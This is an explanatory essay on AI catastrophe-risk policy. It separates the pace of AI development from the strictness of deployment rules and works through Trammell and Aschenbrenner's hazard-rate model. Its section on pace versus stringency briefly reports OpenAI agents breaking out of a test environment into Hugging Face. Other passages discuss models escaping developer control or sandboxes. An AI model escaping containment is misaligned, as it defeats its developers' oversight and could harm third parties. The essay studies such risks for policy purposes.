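# The Pace of AI Development and the Strictness of Deployment Regulation as Separate Decisions in Catastrophe-Risk Policy

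## Two decisions: how fast AI advances and how strictly its use is regulated

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become more capable very quickly, and some researchers, company heads and officials fear it could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. A society that takes this fear seriously has to decide both how fast the most capable AI systems should improve and how strictly to regulate the release and use of existing systems. People often call both slower improvement and stricter regulation "slowing down AI", but a government can do either without the other, and they change the probability of catastrophe in different ways.

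The difference came up in public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take longer to make sure that the models pursue the aims their makers intend, and outside evaluators would check.

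Elon Musk, who heads the rival developer SpaceXAI, first agreed without qualification. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Dario is right." He later added, according to Outlook India's paraphrase, that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public.

If companies followed Amodei's proposal, the best model in the world a year later would be weaker than it would otherwise have been, whereas under Musk's it would be just as strong but fewer people would have access to it. Musk's remark was a forecast, though, and hardly a defence of speed. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, as The Indian Express recalled in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and earlier in the summer of 2026 he had proposed that rival companies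 review each other's models before release, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*. Someone who would like a slower pace but does not expect one has good reason to work on how models are released instead.

### Pace and stringency

The pace of development is how fast the most capable AI systems improve, whether or not anyone outside the developer may use them. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would regulate pace. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Amodei considered such caps but thought developers could game them too easily.

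Stringency is how far rules restrict the release and use of existing systems or require costly safeguards for them. Amodei proposed such a rule in June 2026, modeled on aircraft certification. Third parties would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block a model's release based on the results (The Context, *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'*, 2026).

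A single company can make both decisions about the same model. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI paused the training of its model GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks and then released it to a limited set of users. The pause delayed the model's development, while the limited release restricted who could use it without changing its capabilities.

A rule that applies only to public release does not cover internal use, which is a developer's own use of a model, for example in AI research, before or without public release. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. NDTV noted that this happened during testing, so a ban on public release would not have prevented it. Slower development might have prevented it, or might only have delayed it. The same summer, US officials worried about reports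 that suspected Chinese hackers had gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had already built, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. Slowing later research would not have prevented such access.

Some rules are hard to classify as limits on AI development or on its use. In September, Amodei's preferred mechanism was a "checkpoint" that would require a developer to have a model's alignment certified before release if the model can break out of common sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software). The rule applies at release, but it is meant to slow the development of the most advanced models. Whether it does so depends on how much a developer can gain from a model it isn't allowed to sell.

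Economic models can separate the two decisions more clearly. In the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the level of technology, A, sets how much people could consume, and a policy choice, x, between 0 and 1, sets the share of that amount they actually consume, so consumption is A times x. At x = 1, society uses its technology fully and gives up nothing for safety. A lower x represents bans on risky production methods, or resources devoted to safeguards such as pandemic detection. The pace of development is how fast A grows, and stringency is how far x is below 1. Because A covers technology as a whole, a result about A may not hold for AI alone.

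### How risk adds up over time

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In one of their simulations, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present rate at about 0.1 percent a year to match a figure economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. This rate is assumed, not measured. They also cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is less than one in 870,000 per year, based on the record of past natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species. On these figures, human-made risk is at least 870 times as large as natural risk.

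Cumulative risk, H, is the hazard rate added up over time. When the rate is constant, H is the rate multiplied by the number of years. When the rate changes, H is the area under its curve. H is not itself a probability and can be larger than 1. A catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so the hazard of the tenth year matters only if the world has come through the first nine. With that taken into account, the probability of catastrophe is

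P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718... For small totals P is only a little below H. For large ones it approaches certainty: a hazard of 0.5 percent a year that lasts for 1,000 years gives H = 5 and a probability above 99 percent. A hazard that looks tolerable in any one year is therefore not tolerable if it goes on indefinitely, and the pace of development may affect how long it goes on.

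Suppose the world must cross a risky range of technology levels, from the first dangerous capabilities to the point where good defences against them exist. During the crossing, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent under lax rules and half that under strict rules. The crossing takes 20 years if AI advances slowly and 10 if it advances fast. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Pace | Rules | Hazard rate per year | Years in the range | H | P |
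|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Lax | 0.5% | 20 | 0.10 | about 9.5% |
| Fast | Lax | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 | about 4.9% |
| Slow | Strict | 0.25% | 20 | 0.05 | about 4.9% |
| Fast | Strict | 0.25% | 10 | 0.025 | about 2.5% |

Halving the time and halving the hazard improve the chance of survival equally, because H is the product of the two. But the fast and lax society gets the more advanced technology ten years sooner and uses it freely, while the slow and strict one waits and also accepts restrictions. In the slow and lax case, either change alone removes about 4.6 percentage points of risk, and adding the other removes a further 2.4. If strict rules halved the hazard but also doubled the crossing from 20 years to 40, H would be back at 0.10 and the rules would not have reduced the risk.

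The example leaves a lot out. It treats the far side of the range as safe. It also makes the hazard depend only on the rules, so 20 years of research make the range no safer than 10 would, a claim Amodei denies. Most importantly, it assumes that all the risk is state risk, an assumption that later sections drop.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given technology level, while transition risk comes from moving to a higher level. The difference is roughly like that between the daily danger of keeping explosives in a cellar and the one-time danger of moving them.

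In the slides for a talk with the same title as their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) illustrate state risk with knowledge that the world has and cannot easily lose, such as how to make nuclear weapons or viruses. Knowledge of how to deter an attack or make a vaccine lowers this risk, so a higher level of technology may be more or less dangerous than the one before it. Their examples of transition risk are work at a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared this kind of risk to drawing balls from an urn when some of them may be destructive. Someone who stops drawing avoids this risk, though not others.

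Speed matters much less if the risk is of this second kind. If the same total, H = 0.10, comes from ten steps that each add 0.01, the probability of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent whether the world takes those steps in 20 years or in 10. A faster pace only moves the danger to an earlier date. To lower the total, society would have to make the steps safer or take fewer of them. This holds if a step is equally dangerous whether it comes alone or together with others, and if nothing learned between steps makes the next one safer. People who want to slow AI down generally doubt the second condition.

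AI plausibly brings both kinds of risk. A model that helps criminals break into computers adds to the risk for as long as they can access it. The first training run to produce a system that its developer cannot control is a one-time danger, and Amodei's worry about AI systems that build their own successors is closer to this second kind. Much of the disagreement over pace arises because people have different kinds of risk in mind.

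### Who favours which combination

People tend to associate fast development under lax rules with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write, more cautiously, that one might read the manifesto as the view that x should never be far below 1. Others who oppose a slowdown are harder to place, because a person can reject a slower pace and still want tests before release. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, for example, came out against a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay appeared, Parekh reports. The Trump administration has favoured light regulation, but in June 2026, after an executive order called for a federal review of up to 30 days, it asked OpenAI to hold back the wide release of its newest model, the Washington Examiner reported. The request applied to a finished model and did not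 limit the training of the next one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for advancing technology fast and regulating its use strictly. In their account, growth shortens the time the world spends in dangerous states and makes people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. They say outright that this "is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies". Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so the case for growth depends heavily on that regulation. They call the effect of acceleration ambiguous where the risk comes from development itself. The strictness they recommend for the present is limited to well-targeted measures that do little to slow broad technological progress.

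Amodei favors slow development and strict regulation, but in a mild form. The principles for legislation he proposed at the end of November 2026 include testing, auditing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Advocates of a pause go much further. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Work would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the US could manage without losing to China. Lifland writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, whereas Amodei had hoped that one or two would achieve a great deal. Such a pause would also restrict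 use, since companies could not use their existing models to develop the next ones.

Slow and lax has no obvious advocate. It is the worst of the four combinations in the table because the table assumes only state risk. If today's systems do little harm and the danger lies in the next step up, strict rules on today's systems sacrifice benefits and add little safety, so it makes sense to use existing systems widely and be slow to build more powerful ones. The open letter of 2023 came fairly close to this position. It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but did not ask anyone to stop using GPT-4. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, took a similar position in September 2026, backing Amodei's call for independent auditors and asking in the same post for AI's benefits to spread faster and more broadly, according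 to The Indian Express. Neither position was entirely lax, since the letter also called for new regulators and Nadella wanted the auditors.

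## How the pace of development changes cumulative risk

Suppose the rules on using technology stay as they are and only the speed of progress changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider the case where all the risk is state risk. In the December 2024 version of their paper, they show that faster progress then never raises the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. They prove this with a change of variables, adding up the risk by technology level instead of by year.

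### From years to technology levels

Let A be the technology level, Ȧ the speed at which it rises, and δ(A) the hazard rate at level A. Cumulative risk is then:

H = ∫ δ(A_t) dt

where A_t is the technology level at time t. Now take a small step up in technology, dA. At speed Ȧ this step takes dA/Ȧ years, since time is distance divided by speed. The hazard rate during those years is δ(A), so the step adds δ(A) · dA/Ȧ to the total. Adding up all the steps from today's level upward gives the same H in another form:

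H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The two forms are equal as long as technology keeps rising without limit, so that the world passes each level exactly once. In the second form, speed appears only in the denominator, so going through a range of levels twice as fast halves the risk that range adds, whether the hazard rises or falls along the way.

Even if acceleration lowers cumulative risk, people living through it could easily get the impression that it raises risk. If the next levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one, faster progress makes the hazard rate rise sooner, so each of the coming years is riskier than it would have been. The dangerous years that acceleration avoids would have come later, and nobody observes them. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a possible "illusion of risky growth". They add that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology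 down, whereas in the usual debate mostly people worried about the distant future ask for caution.

The gain from speed can be small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of jumping suddenly to the technology of ten years from now, when the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and grows exponentially at 2 percent a year. The jump lowers H by about 0.011 and raises the probability of survival from about 65 percent to a little under 66. These figures depend on their assumptions, including, for the 65 percent, much stricter regulation in later centuries. If the hazard rate over that decade were ten times as high, the jump would lower H by ten times as much.

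The result also requires every technology that affects the hazard, including defences, to advance together, so it does not cover faster progress in AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. If safeguards improve with time rather than with technology, acceleration can even make catastrophe certain.

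### Why the future has to become safe

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate summed over all time, so humanity can survive indefinitely only if H is finite. That requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero fast enough. A constant rate adds the same amount to H every year, so H grows without limit. A rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of years, still falls too slowly, because the years from 10 to 100 add as much to H as the years from 100 to 1,000, and each later tenfold increase in t adds that amount again. If the rate falls in proportion to 1/t², H is finite.

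When the total hazard H is infinite, a catastrophe is certain eventually. A temporary burst of progress can't change that, because subtracting a finite amount of hazard leaves the total infinite. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the technology level. If technology rises by the same amount every year, the hazard rate falls like 1/t and catastrophe is still certain. If technology instead grows by the same percentage every year, the hazard rate falls exponentially and survival is possible.

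None of this gives reason to think that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up progress because of this result alone would be acting on "blind hope", since technology seems to have raised the hazard so far. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people mostly assert the idea of a temporary "time of perils" without a strong defence. Their own reason for optimism is that richer societies choose stricter regulation.

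Even if catastrophe is certain, its timing matters a great deal. At a constant hazard rate, the expected wait is one divided by the rate, so a world that stops advancing while the hazard is very low may last for a very long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such cases. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) explains the loss by supposing that all progress jumps ahead by one year. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, people swap a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the final and presumably higher one. If progress itself causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year. The essay takes no position on which ending is more likely.

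### A permanent halt and the return to 1924

In permanent stagnation, the extreme case of slow progress, technology stays at one level and so does the hazard rate. If that rate is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is about 1 in 22,000. A lower constant rate would delay catastrophe, but as long as the rate is above zero, the probability of catastrophe still approaches 100 percent over time.

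Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a disaster returns the world to its state in 1924. Although the hazard rate may have been much lower then than it is today, the world would have to go through the nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialisation and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. With enough replays, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

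The example is a good argument against returning to an earlier level of technology, but a weaker one against staying at a fixed level. A world that remained at the level of 1924 would never build nuclear weapons, and much of its remaining risk would be natural. Its hazard rate would still be above zero, so the mathematical result would hold, but the catastrophe might be hundreds of thousands of years away.

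A permanent ban on more capable AI would not be stagnation in this sense either, because medicine, computer security and other fields would continue to improve, and these improvements might also lower the hazard from existing AI. Catastrophe would be certain only if the ban left the hazard rate too high for too long, for instance because no other technology could bring it down. Bostrom (2026) takes this possibility seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that a world that gives up superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would still face existential risk, which seems likely to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person can stay safe by declining to play.

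### Risk from the steps themselves

Russian roulette is closer to pure transition risk. To cover this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on speed. With regulation held fixed, their formula is

δ = k · A^α · Ȧ^ζ

where k is a constant. The exponent α (alpha) sets whether steps at higher levels are more dangerous than earlier ones, and ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Dividing by Ȧ, as before, gives the cumulative risk over a range of technology levels:

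H = ∫ k · A^α · Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Speed now both raises the hazard in each year and reduces the number of years spent in the range. Doubling the speed throughout the range multiplies H by 2^(ζ−1), whatever the value of α. The last column of the table assumes that H for the range was 0.10 before the change, which corresponds to a probability of 9.5 percent.

| ζ | Hazard rate per year | Years in the range | H | P after doubling |
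|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | half | × 0.5 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | half | × 0.71 | 6.8% |
| 1 | × 2 | half | × 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | × 4 | half | × 2 | 18.1% |

The first row is pure state risk. The economist Charles Jones implicitly assumes ζ = 1 in his models of AI risk, so in those models speed has no direct effect on the total risk, only on when it occurs, as in Forethought's example of the lost year.

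For AI, the value of ζ depends on whether risky steps are more or less dangerous when they happen together than one after another. Suppose two companies are each about to train a system that might escape their control. If the combined danger is the same whether they do it in the same month or a year apart, ζ is 1. It is above 1 if doing both at once makes each more dangerous, for example because the same few evaluators have to examine both systems, or because two escaped systems could help each other. It is below 1 if most of the danger lies in a period of adjustment after each new system, since two systems that arrive together may share one such period. People who think that haste in AI is itself dangerous are in effect claiming that ζ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave its value open, and the argument for or against a slower pace can depend entirely on it.

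### Delays, slowdowns and halts

These formulas give different answers for a delay, a slowdown and a permanent halt, even though people use "pause" for all of them.

In a delay, technology stays at its present level for a while and then advances at its old speed. Transition risk doesn't change, because the world still takes all the later steps at the same speed, but state risk rises by the present hazard rate times the length of the delay. The open letter of 2023 proposed a six-month delay. If all technology stood still for that long at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, H would rise by 0.0005, or about one chance in 2,000. That is a small increase to accept if the delay achieves anything useful, but these formulas don't include any benefit from delay.

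The result is different if progress later catches up with the original schedule. Suppose the world would have spent ten years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and then ten years at 1 percent, for an H of 0.11. If it instead spends fifteen years at the lower hazard and five at the higher one, it finishes both periods on the same date, but H from state risk is only 0.065. Slowing down early and speeding up later can therefore reduce state risk. But it is a bad plan if ζ is above 1, because the world takes its most dangerous steps in a rush.

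A slowdown lowers the speed of development over a range of levels. If the speed halves, state risk over that range doubles. Transition risk can change by anything from doubling to halving, depending on ζ. It is 1.41 times as large at ζ = 0.5, unchanged at ζ = 1 and half as large at ζ = 2.

A permanent halt removes all the higher levels from the integral. If transition risk is the only risk, the hazard is zero when the speed is zero, so a full stop is always safest. This is true even when ζ is 0.5 and faster progress is safer than slower progress, with a hundredfold slowdown making the risk of a given range ten times as large. Very slow progress is still riskier than a halt because any positive speed eventually takes the world through every level, though for a few generations the two would look much the same. Any lasting state risk reverses the ranking over an unlimited future, because a halted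 world goes on accumulating that risk forever.

### A very high peak of risk

A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that the argument for speed probably fails if the peak of risk is high enough. The commenter was thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. If risk is low today and further progress means climbing a "risk mountain", stagnation might be better.

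As an illustration, suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today but will rise to 5 percent a year during a later stage of AI development, after which the world is safe. If that stage takes 20 years at the present speed, the hazard rate integrated over it is H = 1, which gives a 63 percent probability of catastrophe. The probability is 39 percent at double speed and 86 percent at half speed. So if the world is going to pass through this stage anyway, and all the risk is state risk, which depends on how long the stage lasts, a higher peak hazard rate makes speed more valuable.

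But the commenter was comparing crossing with stopping. A world that halts just before the peak takes a thousand years to reach H = 1, the same total as a world that crosses at the present speed. The halted world is more likely to have survived at any point before then, and less likely afterwards. On these numbers, someone who cares about the next ten or twenty generations should therefore prefer the halt. The case for crossing depends on concern for what happens after that and on considerable confidence that the far side is safe. Waiting a century and then crossing in the same way does little good, since it raises the probability of catastrophe to 67 percent.

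The objection is even stronger if the peak consists of transition risk, which is probably closer to what people fear from AGI. In that case, moving through the peak faster reduces the danger only if ζ is below 1. At ζ = 1, the probability of catastrophe is 63 percent at every speed, and the only way to avoid that risk is to stop before reaching the peak.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a different case for delay, which is that waiting adds little risk from other sources. It puts natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so postponing superintelligence by a year adds about 0.0001 percent, while the risk from AI falls by about 1 percent. The essay reaches the same conclusion when it includes nuclear war and climate change. Even the 0.1 percent a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use is only a tenth of the claimed gain. The weak point is the claimed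 gain, because a year's delay doesn't make the next step any safer unless people use the year to make it safer. The forum commenter similarly suggested flattening the curve by spending more on safety while growth continued, which would change stringency but not pace.

### How the claim changed between 2019 and 2025

The forum thread responded to the first draft of the argument, which Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, wrote alone in September 2019. In that draft's model, people divide their work between consumption and safety, and the hazard rises with total consumption and falls with total safety spending. Faster growth raises risk at first but lowers it in the long run, and even a short period of stagnation could greatly damage humanity's prospects.

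The draft also included a case in which catastrophe is certain whatever society does, because the hazard grows quickly enough with the size of the economy and research yields less and less. Aschenbrenner thought the sparse evidence made this "surprisingly possible", but set the case aside because no policy could make a difference. The first draft's abstract ended with this possibility, while the abstract of his working paper in 2020 ended with the warning about stagnation. An essay for general readers from the same year, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), argued that faster growth shrinks the area under the risk curve.

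The forum post *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, part of a series written with input from Trammell, argued that some common objections to the model were weak and others strong, and concluded that the paper should not change readers' views much. Trammell later became a co-author of the paper. The 2024 version replaced the division between consumption and safety research with the simpler integral, and gave transition risk its own section. One abstract from that year, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, said that acceleration "typically decreases" the risk of a catastrophe ever occurring. The December abstract added that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous.

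In the abstract of the newest version of their paper, dated December 23, 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the rate of growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to passages reproduced in the business blog 2PM's *Strategy*, this rate can be finite when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1), but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

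A small calculation illustrates this. It assumes that a stretch of technology takes ten years to develop at the present speed and that the state hazard is a constant 0.1 percent a year. It also assumes a transition hazard of 1 percent a year at the present speed, with ζ = 2.

| Speed | Years | H from state risk | H from transition risk | Total H | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 5 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 18.5% |
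| Present | 10 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 10.4% |
| One third | 30 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 6.1% |
| One tenth | 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 10.4% |

The safest speed here is about a third of the present speed, and slowing down tenfold is no safer than not slowing down at all. Faster progress makes people both richer and safer up to the safest speed, beyond which they have to choose between the two. If the transition hazard were 0.01 percent a year instead, the safest speed would be about three times the present one. So the newest claim is compatible with slowing AI down considerably if the steps themselves carry most of the risk and taking them quickly makes them more dangerous.

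## How strict regulation of use changes risk, and why wealth makes it stricter

Suppose instead that technology advances at a fixed pace and only the rules change. With x again standing for the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, so that C = A · x, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α sets how fast the danger grows with technology if the rules stay the same, and β sets how strongly the hazard responds to restrictions. Both are positive, and β is larger than α and larger than 1.

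With β = 2, halving x halves consumption and cuts the hazard to a quarter. Giving up the first tenth of consumption lowers the hazard by 19 percent of its unrestricted value, but going from half of possible consumption to four tenths lowers it by only 9 percent of that value. Safety has diminishing returns like this whenever β is above 1.

Because x also covers safety spending and safety rules everywhere else in the economy, x = 0.5 doesn't mean a ban on half of all AI systems. A narrow rule, such as a ban on one dangerous model that few customers would miss, could lower the hazard considerably and leave x almost unchanged. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the sacrifice they mean, because it leaves out the cost of regulation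 and safety spending that also serves other purposes.

In this model, long-run survival requires rules that become stricter as technology advances, because a fixed restriction only delays the rise in risk. Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. If society permanently halves x, the hazard drops to a quarter of its old level, but it then rises with technology and returns to that level after 69 years.

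Such rules need not make anyone poorer. Replacing x with C/A gives the hazard in another form:

δ = δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β

If consumption stays constant and β is larger than α, the hazard falls as technology advances, because society spends all its gains from new technology on safety. If β is no larger than α, consumption would have to shrink toward zero to avoid an eventual catastrophe, so the assumption that β exceeds α matters a great deal.

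### How a planner would set the rules

Trammell and Aschenbrenner next let an imaginary planner for the whole world choose x at every moment. The planner maximises people's expected well-being and discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho). At 2 percent a year, well-being a century from now counts for about 14 percent as much as well-being today, so this planner is not especially devoted to the distant future. Well-being, or utility, depends on consumption:

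u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Here γ (gamma) is the curvature of utility, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ = 1.5, someone whose consumption doubles values one more unit about 35 percent as much as before.

Loosening the rules so that x rises by 1 percent raises consumption by 1 percent and the hazard by about β percent. The planner weighs the extra consumption against the extra chance of losing v, the discounted value of civilisation's whole future. The best policy makes the two equal:

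C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

The left side is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the added danger. If the left side is larger even at x = 1, no restriction is worth the lost consumption. That tends to be true early on, when people are poor, the hazard is low and the future they can expect is less valuable.

When γ is above 1, the left side falls as people get richer. The right side rises, because more advanced technology is more dangerous and could bring a better future. At some point the two sides meet, and from then on the planner keeps tightening the rules. The hazard rate rises until this turning point and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "existential risk Kuznets curve". In *Securing posterity*, an essay for general readers in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner compared it to the environmental Kuznets curve,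 the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as an economy grows.

The world may need some restrictions before the turning point. The planner waits until then because the formula makes the first small safety measure only moderately effective. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the formula so that the first measures are extremely effective relative to the consumption lost. The planner then restricts consumption slightly from the start, and x falls smoothly even while the hazard is still rising.

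Some evidence suggests that the first measures are cheap. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue for far more spending on prevention. They estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. This would remove about 5 percent of the risk for 0.06 percent of the world's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β would have to be at least 87 near x = 1 to produce such an effect. With β = 2, the same money would reduce the risk by only about 0.1 percent of its value.

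The 1.85 percent comes from Ord's educated guesses, but calculating β requires only the proportional reduction. The estimate doesn't show that β stays this high as restrictions tighten, and β almost certainly falls. But even if β is several times lower than estimated, the planner should choose more safety now.

### Why γ has to exceed 1

Whether humanity can survive indefinitely under the planner's policy depends on γ. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so the value of the future, v, has one too. Consumption continues to grow, which drives the left side of the planner's condition toward zero. Since v no longer grows much, the hazard has to fall. It falls exponentially, so the cumulative risk is finite and indefinite survival is possible.

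If γ is exactly 1, the value of the future grows without limit, though slowly, and the hazard rate falls like 1/t. That decline is just too slow, so catastrophe is certain in the end, as in the previous section's example.

When γ is below 1, more consumption stays so attractive that the planner stops reducing the hazard, even though further reductions are possible. With γ = 0.5, ρ and growth both at 2 percent, α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, so the expected wait for a catastrophe is 200 years.

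Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on values of γ above 1, partly because these produce their main results and partly because they fit the economic evidence, in which estimates up to 2 are standard. These estimates come from how people behave at today's incomes. The survival result holds only if γ stays above 1 when people are many times richer, and nobody has been able to observe whether it does.

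The same ceiling on utility that makes rich people willing to pay for safety also weakens the argument for speed, because it limits how much they gain from getting still richer. Faster growth then improves life mainly in the near future, whereas a catastrophe destroys all later well-being.

### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses ρ = 0.02, γ = 1.5, annual growth of 2 percent, α = 1 and β = 2. It begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is year 75. They chose the parameters to match Stern's figure for the current hazard and to put the turning point near year 100, so that the graph would be clear. The 25 years between now and the turning point therefore reflect that choice and are not a forecast.

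The table follows the best path under these assumptions. Technology and consumption are multiples of their present levels, and the later values are approximate.

| Years from now | Technology | x | Consumption | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 125 | 12 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 225 | 90 | 0.08 | 7.6 | 0.07% |

By the end, society gives up more than 90 percent of what it could consume, but people are still more than seven times as rich as today. Even with such severe restrictions, the hazard takes a century after the turning point to return to its present level. It eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year.

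The planner, who by assumption makes no mistakes, accepts about a 35 percent chance of catastrophe, which leaves a 65 percent chance of surviving forever from now on. More than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the turning point, in the long period when the rules are tightening. "Optimal" means the best trade-off for a planner who discounts the future. Someone who cares more about distant generations would want stricter rules at every stage.

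Regulation still greatly reduces the risk. Under the planner's policy, the probability of catastrophe is about 17 percent after 130 years. If technology advanced at the same pace but x stayed at 1 forever, the probability would pass 50 percent at about that time and later approach certainty.

Changing the pace temporarily matters much less. The sudden ten-year leap from the previous section adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the probability of survival. By the same reasoning, if all technology stood still for ten years and then resumed its old path, that probability would fall by about 0.7 points. On these numbers, a ten-year standstill would improve the odds of survival if it made later technology even one percentage point safer overall.

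Lasting changes in pace have larger effects. If technology permanently advanced twice as fast, cumulative risk would fall by at least half, and the probability of survival would rise from 65 percent to at least 80. Rules that lowered the hazard by a tenth at every technology level would raise survival from 65 percent to about 68, roughly four times the gain from the ten-year leap. But with β = 2, these rules would cost roughly 5 percent of consumption forever, while the leap makes people richer. If well-targeted safety measures are as cheap as Shulman and Thornley believe, the first reductions in the hazard would cost far less.

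The results also depend on how safeguards work. In another version of the model, each unit of consumption gets layers of protection that fail independently. Adding layers is then so effective that x falls only in proportion to 1/t, and the hazard eventually drops by 1 percent a year with the other parameters unchanged. AI safeguards may not be independent, since a model capable enough to get around one may well get around several.

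### Speed without strictness

When the planner sets policy, faster growth lowers cumulative risk, partly because the world becomes rich enough for strict regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still include this mechanism in the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper.

Faster technological progress is much less appealing if the strict regulation never comes. With x fixed at 1 in the simulation, the probability of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 130 years at the present pace, but after about 82 years if technology advances twice as fast. Catastrophe is eventually certain at either pace, so faster progress makes people richer sooner but leaves them several decades less before it happens.

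Late regulation also weakens the case for faster development. Suppose a legislature needs 25 years to agree on rules, however fast technology moves. Until then, the simulated world accumulates a total hazard of about 0.035 at the present pace and 0.046 at double the pace. The faster world also has more dangerous technology when the rules take effect. By contrast, a planner who responds to the technology itself would tighten the rules earlier if technology moved faster.

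Growth can also be too slow for survival. If technology grows in proportion to a power of time, t^k, survival in the model with these parameters requires k to be above 5. With slower growth, people get richer too gradually for their demand for safety to reduce the hazard fast enough. This result concerns survival over infinite time, so it provides little evidence about whether a slower decade would be harmful.

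Patience, like wealth, can make a society stricter. Late in the simulation, having twice as much technology at a given date lowers the hazard by about 13 percent. Halving the planner's discount rate, so that future people count for more, lowers it by about 43 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise that the effects of growth and patience can be similar in size. With their values of α and β, however, growth has the larger effect only if γ exceeds 3, which is well above the usual estimates.

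Expected growth can also justify stricter rules. People who expect a much better future have more to lose, so the planner restricts dangerous activities before any of the new wealth exists. Someone who believes AI will soon bring extraordinary prosperity therefore has a reason to accept tighter rules on it now.

Regulation can change whether faster progress raises or lowers transition risk. Once the planner starts restricting consumption, the threshold for ζ below which faster progress lowers this risk rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is well above 1 for ordinary values of β and γ. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner sets stricter rules that year.

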